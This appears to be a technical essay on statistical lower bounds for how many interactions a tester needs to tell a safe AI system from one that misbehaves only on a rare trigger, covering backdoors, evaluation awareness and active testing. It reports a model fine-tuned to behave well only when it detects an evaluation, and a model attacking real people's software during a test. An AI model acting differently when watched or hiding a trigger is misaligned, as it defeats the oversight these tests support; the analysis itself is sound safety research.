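# How many interactions it takes to learn safe behaviour from many users: sample-complexity lower bounds when triggers are rare

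## PAC guarantees, rare triggers and Le Cam's two-point method

A sample-complexity lower bound is a proof that no method can reach a stated level of reliability with fewer than a certain number of observations. The idea comes from statistics, where Abraham Wald set out the worst-case approach in the 1940s. It applies to anyone judging or training a system from a limited number of interactions with its users. The bounds matter most when a safe system and a dangerous one behave differently only in some rare situation, called a *trigger*.

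A developer whose assistant has handled 1,000 conversations without harm has learned rather little about a situation that arises once in 1,000 conversations. If each conversation has a 0.1% chance of containing that situation, all 1,000 miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so an assistant that does harm every time the situation comes up would still have a clean record that often. The same record is strong evidence of safe behaviour in a situation that arises once in 100 conversations, since the chance that all 1,000 miss it is about 1 in 23,000. Lower bounds extend this reasoning to every possible test, not only waiting for harm to happen.

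### The guarantee and the setting

The standard target in the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. A method meets it if its answer has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, a developer who wants to know an assistant's failure rate to within half a percentage point, and accepts missing that target one time in twenty, sets ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05. The guarantee allows for δ because a finite sample may be unrepresentative, and for ε because even a representative sample rarely gives the exact rate.

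Sample complexity is the smallest number of observations with which some method meets the guarantee in every world of a stated class. Balanov, Bendory and Edidin (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models*, define it in a form that comes to this:

n*(ε, δ) = the smallest n such that [min over methods] [max over worlds] P(error > ε) ≤ δ

The method is chosen first, then the world that is worst for it. Proving an upper bound on n* only requires showing that one method works, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every possible method.

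A lower bound describes the worst world in a class. If the bound is 10,000 observations, any method that uses fewer misses the guarantee in at least one world, but other worlds may be easy. An assistant that fails half the time will show a failure within ten interactions 99.9% of the time, even if it belongs to a class whose hardest members take thousands. Dropping the worst case would make the question trivial, because a tester who calls every system unsafe needs no data and is right about every unsafe system. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, call the best performance in the worst world the minimax criterion. They also separate the PAC goal, which scores only the final answer, from regret, which adds up the losses from every decision, so a learner can meet a PAC guarantee even if it did a good deal of damage while learning.

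Now the setting. There are N users with m interactions each, so n = N·m interactions in all, and each interaction meets the trigger with probability p, the trigger rate. In the simplest version the interactions are independent and p is the same for everyone, so 1,000 users with one conversation each are worth exactly as much as ten users with 100 each. That is often false. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers tested on data with very little snow. A customer in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip, while a customer elsewhere may never see any. The number of users then matters separately from the number of interactions, and the trigger rate in real use, p_D, can be far above the rate p in testing. (Srivastava writes ε for p, δ for p_D and m for n.)

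### The two-point argument

Lucien Le Cam's two-point method is the simplest general way to prove a lower bound. The tester knows exactly what two possible worlds look like and must work out which one is real. If this easier problem takes many observations, so does the full problem, which includes both worlds and usually many more.

The first step is to pick two worlds that need different answers. Under the separation condition in Han (2021), *Le Cam's two-point method*, the losses of any answer in the two worlds must add up to at least some fixed positive amount, so no answer is good in both. For failure rates, it is enough that the two true rates differ by more than 2ε, because then no estimate is within ε of both.

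We can use any learner to test which world produced the data by checking which side of the midpoint between the two rates its estimate falls on. If the learner is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ in each world, the test is wrong with probability at most δ in each. So if n interactions are too few for any test to achieve that error rate, they are too few for any learner to achieve that accuracy, whatever its algorithm or computing power.

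Then add the two error probabilities. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of a single interaction in the two worlds, and P₀ⁿ and P₁ⁿ those of the whole record of n interactions. A test amounts to a set A of records on which it answers "world 1". It errs in world 0 with probability P₀ⁿ(A), and in world 1 with probability 1 − P₁ⁿ(A). The sum is

1 − [P₁ⁿ(A) − P₀ⁿ(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The likelihood-ratio test, which picks the world under which the record is more probable, turns the inequality into an equality, as Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note. So the bound on the sum is exact. If both errors are to be at most 5%, the total variation distance between the two records must reach at least 0.9.

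The same argument also bounds an estimator's error. Srivastava shows that when the two worlds are equally likely, the expected error is at least a quarter of the gap between their true values, times 1 − TV. The midpoint step loses a factor of two. On any record, the distances from the estimate to the two true values add up to at least the gap, and averaging that directly over the two worlds gives a bound of half the gap, times 1 − TV.

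What remains is to bound TV(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ), and this is where n enters.

### From one interaction to n

*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) explains that total variation does not "tensorise", meaning that the distance for one draw, here one interaction, does not determine the distance for n draws, even approximately. If one draw has distance τ, then n draws have a distance between √n·τ and n·τ, up to constant factors and a cap at 1, and both extremes occur. There are two standard ways around this problem.

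Coupling is the more intuitive. For any two distributions one can build a pair of random observations, the first with the distribution of world 0 and the second with that of world 1, that differ with probability exactly τ. Srivastava's proof takes n independent copies of such a pair. All n pairs agree with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ. When they do, the tester sees the same record in both worlds and gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Therefore

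1 − TV(P₀ⁿ, P₁ⁿ) ≥ (1 − τ)ⁿ

If the two systems act identically except on the trigger, and can always be told apart when it occurs, then τ = p. With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, the two error probabilities sum to at least 0.37, so at least one of them is 18% or more, whatever the test. Getting both down to 5% takes at least 2,302 interactions. The simple rule "call the system unsafe if it ever does harm" achieves this with 2,995, so in this case the lower bound is close to what a workable method needs.

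The other route goes through the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average of ln(P₀/P₁) over data from world 0. It has the property that total variation lacks: over independent observations it adds up, so n interactions have divergence n·KL. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in the late 1970s, converts it back into total variation:

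1 − TV ≥ ½·exp(−KL)

The proof bounds the overlap between the two distributions from below. The overlap is the sum, over all possible records, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 − TV. The sum of the larger ones is at most 2. The product of the smaller and the larger is P₀·P₁, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σ√(P₀P₁))² ≤ 2·overlap. Σ√(P₀P₁) is also the average of √(P₁/P₀) in world 0, which by Jensen's inequality is at least exp(−KL/2). The overlap is therefore at least ½·exp(−KL). The average of the two error probabilities is at least half the overlap, so for n interactions it is at least ¼·exp(−n·KL). The lecture notes *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* derive the same expression as a lower bound on the larger of the two errors.

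Many textbooks use Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), for this step. It works well for small divergences but tells us nothing once the KL exceeds 2, because total variation distance is never above 1. A lower bound on n derived from it therefore levels off as the allowed error δ shrinks, whereas the bound from Bretagnolle–Huber correctly keeps growing in proportion to ln(1/δ).

### Telling a 1% failure rate from 2%

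Let the assistant fail in 1% of interactions in world 0 and in 2% in world 1, and let the tester want both error probabilities at or below 5%. For two yes/no rates a and b, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give the divergence as

kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.02 the first term is −0.00693 and the second is 0.01005, which leaves 0.00312. The average error must be at most 0.05, so ¼·exp(−0.00312·n) ≤ 0.05, and n is at least ln(5)/0.00312. That comes to about 516 interactions. (Swapping the worlds gives a divergence of 0.00391 and a weaker bound of 412. Both are valid, so the larger one counts.)

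The bound of 516 interactions is too low by a factor of three. With that many, the tester expects about five failures in one world and ten in the other, and counts that small vary too much to tell the worlds apart at the 5% standard. By the usual normal approximation, a test that counts failures needs about 1,550 interactions. The tester then expects 15 or 16 failures in one world and 31 in the other, and sets the cutoff near 22. No test based on the same data does appreciably better than counting.

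Part of that gap is easy to close with the data-processing inequality, on which Gerchinovitz and colleagues build their results. No processing of the data can increase the divergence between two worlds, and reducing the whole record to the test's yes/no output is a form of processing. A test with both errors at 5% outputs "world 1" with probability 0.05 in one world and 0.95 in the other, and kl(0.05, 0.95) is 2.65. So n·0.00312 must be at least 2.65, which raises the bound from 516 to 850.

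### Counts near 1/p and counts near 1/difference²

The table applies the two approaches to several pairs of failure rates, with both error probabilities set at 5%. In the last column, the entry for 0% against 1% is for the rule that raises the alarm at the first failure. The other entries are normal approximations for a test that counts failures.

| Rates to tell apart | Coupling: at least | KL with Bretagnolle–Huber: at least | A simple test needs |
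|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 1% | 230 | 161 | 299 |
| 1% and 2% | 230 | 516 | about 1,550 |
| 10% and 11% | 230 | 3,066 | about 10,200 |
| 50% and 51% | 230 | 8,046 | about 27,000 |
| 1% and 1.1% | 2,302 | about 34,000 | about 112,000 |

The first four pairs all differ by one percentage point, but the fourth requires about 90 times as many interactions as the first. Coupling gives the same bound for all four because it uses only the distance for a single draw. It is the better tool for rare, unmistakable events but a poor one for noisy rates.

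Avital and colleagues give a formula that covers both. For two failure rates a and b, the total variation distance over n interactions is, up to constant factors, the smallest of three quantities:

1,  n·|a − b|,  √n·|a − b| / √((a + b)(2 − a − b))

Setting a = 0 and b = p compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on a trigger. The last quantity is then about √(np/2), and the distance becomes substantial once n is around 1/p. A single failure rules out the system that never fails, so the tester only has to wait for the first one, and halving the trigger's frequency doubles the expected wait.

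Suppose both rates lie near some base rate r, a small gap g apart. The last quantity becomes √n·g divided by 2√(r(1 − r)), so n has to be of the order of r(1 − r)/g², and halving the gap quadruples the number of interactions needed. A single failure cannot distinguish the two worlds, because failures occur in both. The expected numbers of failures differ by n·g, and this difference has to exceed the random variation in each count, which is about √(n·r(1 − r)).

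Both laws follow from a classical result recalled by Vallinayagam and colleagues. At a fixed confidence, the sample complexity of telling two worlds apart is proportional to 1/H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P₀ − √P₁)² over all outcomes. Against a system that never fails, H² is close to p. For two nearby rates, it is close to g²/(4r(1 − r)). The classical result treats the two kinds of error alike, but safety testers often need to distinguish them because missing a dangerous system may be far worse than a false alarm. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) extends the result to separate limits on the two errors, for any limits up to 1/8, again up to constant factors.

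The number of observations needed can grow faster than 1/difference². Balanov and colleagues study weak signals of strength β that depend on a hidden variable, such as an unrecorded type of user. If two worlds first differ at order r in powers of β (here r is not the base rate), telling them apart takes on the order of 1/β^(2r) observations. Suppose half the users push a measured score up by β, the other half push it down by β, and nobody records who is who. The effect then changes only the spread of the scores, at order β², and not their average, so the number of observations needed rises from about 1/β² to about 1/β⁴. For β = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 100 to 10,000.

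These counts also assume that the tester records each outcome correctly. If a grader's mistakes can shift the observed failure rate by half a percentage point in either direction, a true 1% and a true 2% can both show up as 1.5%, and no number of interactions will distinguish them. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that contamination below the order of H² (about 0.0017 for 1% against 2%) changes the sample complexity by at most a constant factor. Above that level, a relatively tiny increase in contamination can raise the count by a polynomial factor for some pairs of distributions. A tester with only a rough estimate of the grader's error rate may therefore be unable to estimate the required sample size.

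### When two worlds are too few

For a single number, such as one failure rate, two worlds usually suffice for a good lower bound. Polyanskiy, Suresh and Wu (2017) give a reason in *Sample complexity of population recovery*. Finding the hardest pair of worlds for such a quantity is a linear programme (a linear objective under linear constraints), and its dual yields an estimator. The best two-world lower bound therefore tends to be close to what a good estimator achieves.

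Le Cam's two-point method gives weak bounds when the answer has many parts. If a learner must find the right response to each of a hundred situations, two worlds that differ in one situation capture only the loss from that one. Assouad's method uses a world for every combination of a set of yes/no features, treats each feature as its own two-point problem and adds up the losses. Bounds for learning responses to many different rare cases need many worlds in this way. Fano's method uses M well-separated worlds and requires the learner to identify the real one. In the version that Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove, the average probability of identifying it correctly is at most (K + ln 2)/ln M, where K is the average divergence of the worlds' data from a common reference distribution. With 1,024 worlds and a 95% success rate, K must be at least about 5.9, and this minimum grows with ln M.

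Chen and colleagues cite linear bandits as a case where the difference is large. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action whose average reward is a linear function of d unknown numbers. The true sample complexity grows like d²/ε², but the earlier lower bound for interactive learners, which in essence generalises the two-point method, grows only like d/ε². With d = 100, that bound is too low by a factor of about 100.

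Bandits raise a second difficulty, because the learner chooses which data to collect, so the distribution of the data depends on the learner as well as on the world. The classical form of Fano's method does not cover that case. Chen and colleagues replace its requirement that the worlds be well separated for every possible answer. They ask how often the learner's output would be good by chance if its data came from a reference distribution unconnected to the real world, which they call ghost data. If the output would rarely be good on ghost data, and the real data are hard to tell from ghost data, the learner must often fail. The methods of Le Cam, Assouad and Fano are all special cases of this argument, which also holds for testers who pick each input after seeing the earlier answers.

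## Telling a safe system from one that fails on a rare trigger

Srivastava's main theorem applies the two-point method to passive testing, in which the tester draws inputs at random from a fixed distribution and looks only at the outputs. In one world the system is safe. In the other it gives exactly the same outputs as the safe system, except on a set of trigger inputs that arrive with probability p in testing and p_D in real use. The tester has to estimate the risk in use, meaning the average loss per interaction on a scale from 0 to 1. (Srivastava has separate theorems for testers who choose their inputs, for triggers that cryptography hides, and for testers with access to the system's internals.)

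Whatever method the tester uses, Srivastava proves that the expected error in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(p_D·L/4)·(1 − p)ⁿ

where L, the loss gap, is the difference between the unsafe system's average loss on trigger inputs and its average loss on all others. If it does the worst possible harm on every trigger and none elsewhere, L = 1.

### From a single draw to the error in the estimate

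The two systems differ only on trigger inputs, which have a total probability of p in testing, so the total variation (TV) distance between them for one interaction is at most p. By the coupling argument, 1 − TV for n interactions is at least (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that every test misses the trigger.

If the unsafe system's average loss is ℓ₁ on the trigger and ℓ₀ off it, its risk is p_D·ℓ₁ + (1 − p_D)·ℓ₀. The safe system's risk is ℓ₀, so the two risks differ by p_D·L, where L = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. The expected error is at least (p_D·L/4)·(1 − TV), which gives the theorem.

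The trigger rate in testing, p, determines how fast evidence arrives, while the rate in use, p_D, determines how much a mistake matters. If both rates were 0.001, the two risks would differ by only 0.001, and a tester who answered "no risk" without running any tests would be off by at most that much. The bound is large only if the trigger is much more common in use than in testing. Srivastava's example is a language model whose makers test it on text with almost no toxic language, while some of its users write almost entirely in toxic language.

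The table takes p = 0.001, p_D = 0.1 and L = 1, so the true risk is either 0 or 0.1.

| Interactions | Chance that all miss the trigger | Srivastava's bound: error at least | Smallest achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.0226 | 0.0475 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.0092 | 0.0269 |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.0012 | 0.0047 |

With no data, the tester's best answer is 0.05, which is off by 0.05 in either world. A hundred interactions reduce that worst-case error by only 5%.

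Srivastava leaves open whether any method matches the bound. For these two worlds, the exact optimum is easy to work out and is shown in the last column. The tester answers 0.1 after any failure and 0.1·s/(1 + s) after a clean record, where s = (1 − p)ⁿ. This makes the expected error the same in both worlds. No method can improve on this, because if the unsafe world has prior probability 1/(1 + s), a clean record leaves the two worlds equally likely, and every answer between 0 and 0.1 then has the same average error. The theorem's dependence on n is therefore right, but its constant is too small by a factor of between two and four.

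This tester knows p_D in advance, which is a strong assumption. Srivastava remarks that the plain average of the test losses also reaches the right rate. That seems to be a mistake, because the average converges to the risk in testing, which is 0.001 here, rather than to 0.1. Test data can't correct this. If p_D might be 0.1 or 0.5, the test records look the same in both cases but the risks differ by 0.4, so in one of them the expected error stays at 0.2 or more after any number of tests. A tester who finds the trigger still needs information about the users to know how often it will occur.

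### How many interactions a verdict takes

Often the tester wants only a verdict, safe or unsafe, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true. The two error probabilities can then sum to at most 10%. For p = 0.001, the coupling bound shows that the smallest possible sum after n interactions is 0.999ⁿ, so any test needs at least 2,302 interactions. The obvious test, which calls the system unsafe if a failure appears, needs 2,995 because its chance of missing an unsafe system is 0.999ⁿ, which must fall to 5%.

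The two counts differ because the lower bound restricts only the sum of the errors. With 2,302 interactions, the obvious test has a 0% error rate on the safe system and 10% on the unsafe one. To balance the errors, the tester can call the system unsafe in a random 5% of the cases where the record is clean. The false-alarm rate on the safe system is then 5%, and the tester misses the unsafe system with probability 0.95·0.999ⁿ, which reaches 5% at n = 2,943. This is the true minimum for 5% errors on both sides, since after a clean record the tester can only guess with some fixed probability. Few testers would randomise a safety verdict to save 52 interactions, so 2,995, the count without randomising, is the more useful figure.

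Srivastava gets nearly the same number, 2,996, from the formula ln(1/δ)/p, where δ is the allowed chance of missing the trigger. In the theorem, detection "requires" this many interactions, but the proof shows only that this many are enough, because it uses the inequality (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ exp(−np), which overstates the chance of a miss. At p = 0.001 the formula gives just one interaction more than needed. For a common trigger, with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it gives six interactions, but five are enough because 0.5⁵ is about 3%.

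A tester who stops at the first failure spends fewer interactions on unsafe systems, about 950 on average in this example. Only the systems that pass cost the full 2,995. The count also depends on the trigger rate that the tester has in mind. For a trigger that arises once in 10,000 interactions it is 29,956, and for one in a million about three million. (What a clean record proves when the tester has no particular p in mind is a matter for confidence bounds.)

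### Failures that look like ordinary failures

Srivastava assumes that the two systems' outputs never overlap on trigger inputs, so a single output on such an input is enough to identify the unsafe system. The lower bound does not need this assumption, because total variation distance is never above 1, so the distance for one interaction is at most p whether or not the outputs overlap. Only the claim that 2,995 interactions are enough depends on it, because the tester must then recognise the failure the first time it appears.

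Testing is harder when the two systems' outputs on trigger inputs overlap. If those outputs are at most a distance c apart, the distance for one interaction is at most c·p, which replaces p in the count. (Srivastava's proposition has "at least c", but its proof uses "at most c", which is correct.) For example, if the unsafe system does harm on only one trigger input in ten, then c = 0.1 and the tester needs at least 23,025 interactions. The obvious test needs 29,956.

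The problem is harder when the safe system also fails sometimes, as real assistants do for many reasons. Srivastava does not treat this case. If a safe system fails in 1% of interactions, it will fail about 30 times in 2,995, and the rule "call it unsafe if a failure appears" will almost always misclassify it. The tester has to count failures and decide whether there are too many. In the next table, the trigger always adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, and both error probabilities are again at most 5%.

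| Safe system's failure rate | Unsafe system's failure rate | Every test needs at least | Counting failures needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2,943 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | about 3,480 | about 5,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,620 | about 15,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 55,900 | about 112,000 |
| 10% | 10.1% | about 480,000 | about 980,000 |

The first lower bound is the exact minimum calculated above, and the others come from the KL divergence and the data-processing inequality. In the 1% row, a tester who runs 112,000 interactions expects about 1,124 failures from the safe system and 1,236 from the unsafe one, and judges a system unsafe if it fails more than about 1,179 times. Srivastava's bound of 2,302 is valid in every row, but it is far below the number of interactions needed in the lower rows.

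A background failure rate of 0.01% is only a tenth of what the trigger adds, but it means the tester has to wait for the third failure, instead of the first, before flagging the system.

These figures assume that the tester records only whether each interaction failed. A tester who also reads the failures can need far fewer interactions. Suppose the safe system's 1% of failures are wrong dates and broken links, while the trigger makes the unsafe system reveal passwords. The tester can then count only revealed passwords, and the first row applies. The relevant background rate is how often a safe system fails *in the same way* as the unsafe one. That rate may be almost zero for a flagrant harm, but it could be several per cent for something like slightly bad medical advice, where I expect the lower rows to be closer to the truth.

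Srivastava also assumes that the two systems give identical outputs on every input outside the trigger set, which may make testing look harder than it is. If the training that created the hidden failure also left some harmless trace in the system's ordinary outputs, every interaction provides a little evidence. For example, if the safe system ends its answers with a question 50% of the time and the unsafe one does so 55% of the time, about 1,080 interactions are enough to tell them apart, even if none of them meets the trigger. However, the tester must know which trace to look for, and Srivastava's bounds are for the worst case, where there is none. Srivastava adds that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such hidden conditions.

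### Tests that never meet the trigger

When p = 0, the factor (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every n. The tester gets the same record from both systems however long the testing goes on, and with p_D = 0.1 and L = 1 the worst-case error stays at 0.05, the same as with no data. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because two worlds with different right answers produce the same distribution of data.

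Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that tests of AI systems can fail to distinguish a well-behaved system from one that behaves well only under test-like conditions. The paper defines an "alignment hypothesis" as a full account of how a system behaves in every possible interaction. A test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of test results. This condition may not hold if systems can respond to a signal correlated with testing, such as the style of the prompts. For a well-behaved system, there may then be another that behaves identically when the signal is present and differently when it is absent, and good test results can't show which of the two was tested.

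Santos-Grueiro counts a system as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that carries some information about whether it is being tested. Such a system can still have a p above zero. If it misreads one test interaction in 1,000 as real use and misbehaves there, then p = 0.001 and 2,995 interactions will probably expose it. The impossibility holds only when the signal never fails in testing or the tests leave out the relevant inputs altogether.

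Santos-Grueiro built such a system by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, with standard supervised training. The resulting model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the signs were only implicit. The experiment shows that someone can build such a model on purpose, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces one by accident. Santos-Grueiro does not claim to have detected any intent to deceive.

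### Whether testing and use really differ

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which concerns how easily a monitor can catch a system that misbehaves. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

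Three more facts are needed to work out from the 96% how far p falls below p_D. One is how often the model has the same thought in real use. If it also wondered about being in a test in 96% of ordinary conversations, the thought would not separate testing from use. The newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* gives a comparison of this kind for earlier models, using a method that translates a model's internal states into words. The method found unspoken suspicion of a test in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, against less than 1% of normal use. So, at least in those models, the suspicion does help distinguish testing from use.

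Another question is whether the thought of being tested changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates awareness of a test from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way regardless. A model can be fully aware and fully invariant, in which case awareness does not make p and p_D differ. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 is more relevant to this question than the 96% figure. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, however, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

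Awareness can also make p *larger* than p_D. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If a model does harm because it believes nothing is real, that belief is the trigger, and it is presumably more common in tests, so testing would exaggerate the risk in use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. The model also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed.

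Testing could still expose a model that considered it might be in a test in 96% of runs, even if it misbehaved in exactly the other 4%. Then p would be 4%, and 74 independent runs would reveal the problem with 95% probability. The number of runs needed would rise to 2,995 if the model failed to consider this in only one run in 1,000. However, this calculation relies on the model's written reasoning, and the model may have suspected a test in some of the remaining 4% of runs without writing so, as earlier models did. The runs also came from a single test, and the rate may differ in others.

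The finding therefore makes a gap between p and p_D more plausible without measuring either rate. Measuring p_D requires data from real use, where a trigger with p_D = 0.1 is far easier to find. A monitor that recognises every failure would detect one within 29 interactions with 95% probability, but the system may have done the harm by then. Monitors that read a model's actions and reasoning are also becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, that many of the properties such monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

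## Choosing the test inputs, secret triggers and access to internals

Most safety testers choose each prompt, look at the answer and follow up anything odd, rather than drawing prompts at random. The count of 2,995 interactions for a trigger that arises once in 1,000 assumed passive testing, so testers who choose their prompts might need fewer. Whether they do depends mostly on how much they know about where the trigger lies.

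### A trigger with no pattern

Srivastava's theorem on adaptive testing covers a tester who knows nothing about the trigger's location. A random process puts each possible input in the trigger set with probability p, and the tester does not see the outcome. Outside the set, the unsafe system behaves exactly like the safe one.

Choosing the prompts gains nothing here. Until a prompt meets the trigger, every answer is one that the safe system would also have given. The tester's next choice can depend only on such answers, and they contain no information about where the trigger set lies. Each new prompt therefore hits the set with probability p, whatever came before. The chance of any hit in n prompts is at most n·p, and without a hit the tester cannot tell the two systems apart. Srivastava concludes that the expected error in the estimated risk, in the worst case, is at least

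(p·L/4)·(1 − n·p)

where L is the loss gap, as before.

The factor 1 − n·p is weaker than necessary. At p = 0.001 it reaches zero after 1,000 prompts, although 1,000 prompts all miss the trigger 37% of the time. The exact expression, (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies when the tester chooses the prompts, because the construction makes membership of the trigger set independent across any n different inputs. Srivastava remarks that the expression requires independent random draws and so does not carry over, but independent membership is enough. A tester who chooses every prompt therefore needs 2,995 of them for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, the same number as a passive tester.

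The theorem also needs real use to be spread over many inputs, a condition that Srivastava mentions in the abstract but not in the theorem. If every user sent the same prompt, the tester could try that prompt once and know the risk, yet the formula would still give an error of about p·L/4. The bound holds if no n inputs account for more than half of real use.

### Triggers with structure

Real triggers often follow a pattern, such as a topic, a language or a date, which testers can exploit. How much this helps varies widely.

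Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study a case where choosing the test inputs helps little. All the failures lie in one unbroken block of inputs, but the block's position is random. Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible inputs and either none of them fail or a block of 1,049 does, so that p is about 0.001. Their argument shows that no tester with 249 or fewer prompts, however chosen, can estimate the number of failing inputs to within 524 with a success rate of two-thirds. The pattern becomes useful with more prompts. A tester who tries every 1,049th input is certain to hit the block within 999 prompts and has a 95% chance of hitting it within about 950. That is about a third of the 2,995 prompts needed for a scattered trigger, but still close to 1/p.

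A cutoff is far easier to find than a block. Suppose an assistant becomes unsafe in every conversation beyond some length. A tester can expose the problem with one very long conversation, then locate the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. Ten more tests narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, explain such differences with a quantity they call the star number. Consider a safe system and a set of inputs where, for each input, some possible unsafe system fails on that input and no other in the set. Testing one input gives no information about the rest, so the tester has to try them all. The star number is the size of the largest such set, allowing any system in the class to serve as the safe one.

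A learner chooses which inputs to have labelled and must find a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs. Detecting a trigger requires ε to be below p, because a rule that ignores the trigger is wrong on a share p of inputs. If the labels contain no mistakes, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels or the star number, whichever is smaller. For cutoffs, the star number is 2, and on the order of ln(1/ε) labels are enough. For blocks of any width, the star number is infinite, and choosing the inputs barely improves on random sampling. But if the block is known to cover at least a tenth of the range, the star number is between 20 and 22.

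Sometimes the tester knows enough about the system's structure that random inputs are sufficient. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Assuming that the system computes some parity function therefore rules out rare failures, and five random tests expose a wrong function with 97% probability.

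### Hints in the ordinary answers

A tester can also do better if the system's answers to harmless inputs contain clues. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies image classifiers with a backdoor, meaning a planted trigger that makes the classifier output a label of the attacker's choice. The tester has a list of candidate triggers, and knows which backdoored classifiers are possible and how each would respond to each candidate. The tester must name a trigger that works on the classifier being tested.

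Two constructed families of classifiers look equally hard to test because, in both, each candidate trigger works on exactly one classifier and all candidates produce the same mix of labels across the family. In the "fast" family, the labels from unsuccessful triggers divide the main group of classifiers in half, and different triggers divide it in different ways, so the labels together identify a classifier within that group. In the "slow" family, each unsuccessful trigger may eliminate only one classifier from a particular group. With k candidate triggers, where k is at least 12, the tester needs log₂(2k/3) queries for the fast family and k/3 − 1 for the slow one. A tester who learns only whether each trigger worked needs k − 1 queries for either family.

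| Candidate triggers | Fast family | Slow family | Tester sees only success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

Hwang and Seok then trained real classifiers to behave in these ways. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the design, so the counts in the table apply to the trained systems too. However, they deliberately built in the hints and gave the tester a complete description of every possibility. The experiment therefore shows how valuable hints can be, but it doesn't measure how often real backdoors leave them.

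Hwang and Seok cite other work showing that approximate or alternative versions of a real trigger can set off the same behaviour, so a tester can reveal it without finding the original trigger. They also cite an attack called BELT that suppresses near-matches, so an attacker can reduce this advantage. Srivastava's construction is the extreme case, in which no near-matches work and the tester gets no hints about the trigger.

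### Hiding real use from the tester

The adaptive bound contains p·L where the passive bound has p_D·L, because the trigger set is random with respect to real use as well and so covers, on average, only a share p of what users send. This makes the bound very small. With p = 0.001 and L = 1, it gives an error of only 0.000225 after 100 prompts. Srivastava says the larger gap, p_D·L, arises only if real use relies on privileged information, and treats this as a matter for cryptography.

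It does not need cryptography. Suppose that chance picks the trigger set as before, and then picks a distribution of real use that gives this particular set a total probability of p_D. The tester sees neither. The risks of the two systems now differ by p_D·L, whichever trigger set came up. The rest of the argument is unchanged, because each new prompt still hits the set with probability p and the two systems give the same answers until one does. The expected error in the worse case is therefore at least

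(p_D·L/4)·(1 − n·p)

even for a tester with unlimited computing power. With p = 0.001, p_D = 0.1 and L = 1, this comes to 0.0225 after 100 prompts. The best possible tester does exactly as well here as in the passive case, with an error of 0.0269 after 1,000 prompts.

This version assumes that the tester doesn't know the distribution of real prompts. A tester who knew it could sample prompts from it, would meet the trigger at rate p_D, and would need only 29 prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. The assumption can be realistic, since a developer may not know before release what people will ask.

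Srivastava's abstract gives another bound, p_D·L/16, which holds without cryptography "when D_dep is supported over a sufficiently large domain" (D_dep is the distribution of real use). The theorem in the body of the paper does not establish this bound when p_D is much larger than p. A large domain is not enough, because a tester who knows the distribution can still sample from it. If real use is hidden, the argument above gives at least p_D·L/16, provided n·p is at most ¾. The discrepancy seems to be unresolved, as there appears to be no later version of the paper and no substantive reply to it.

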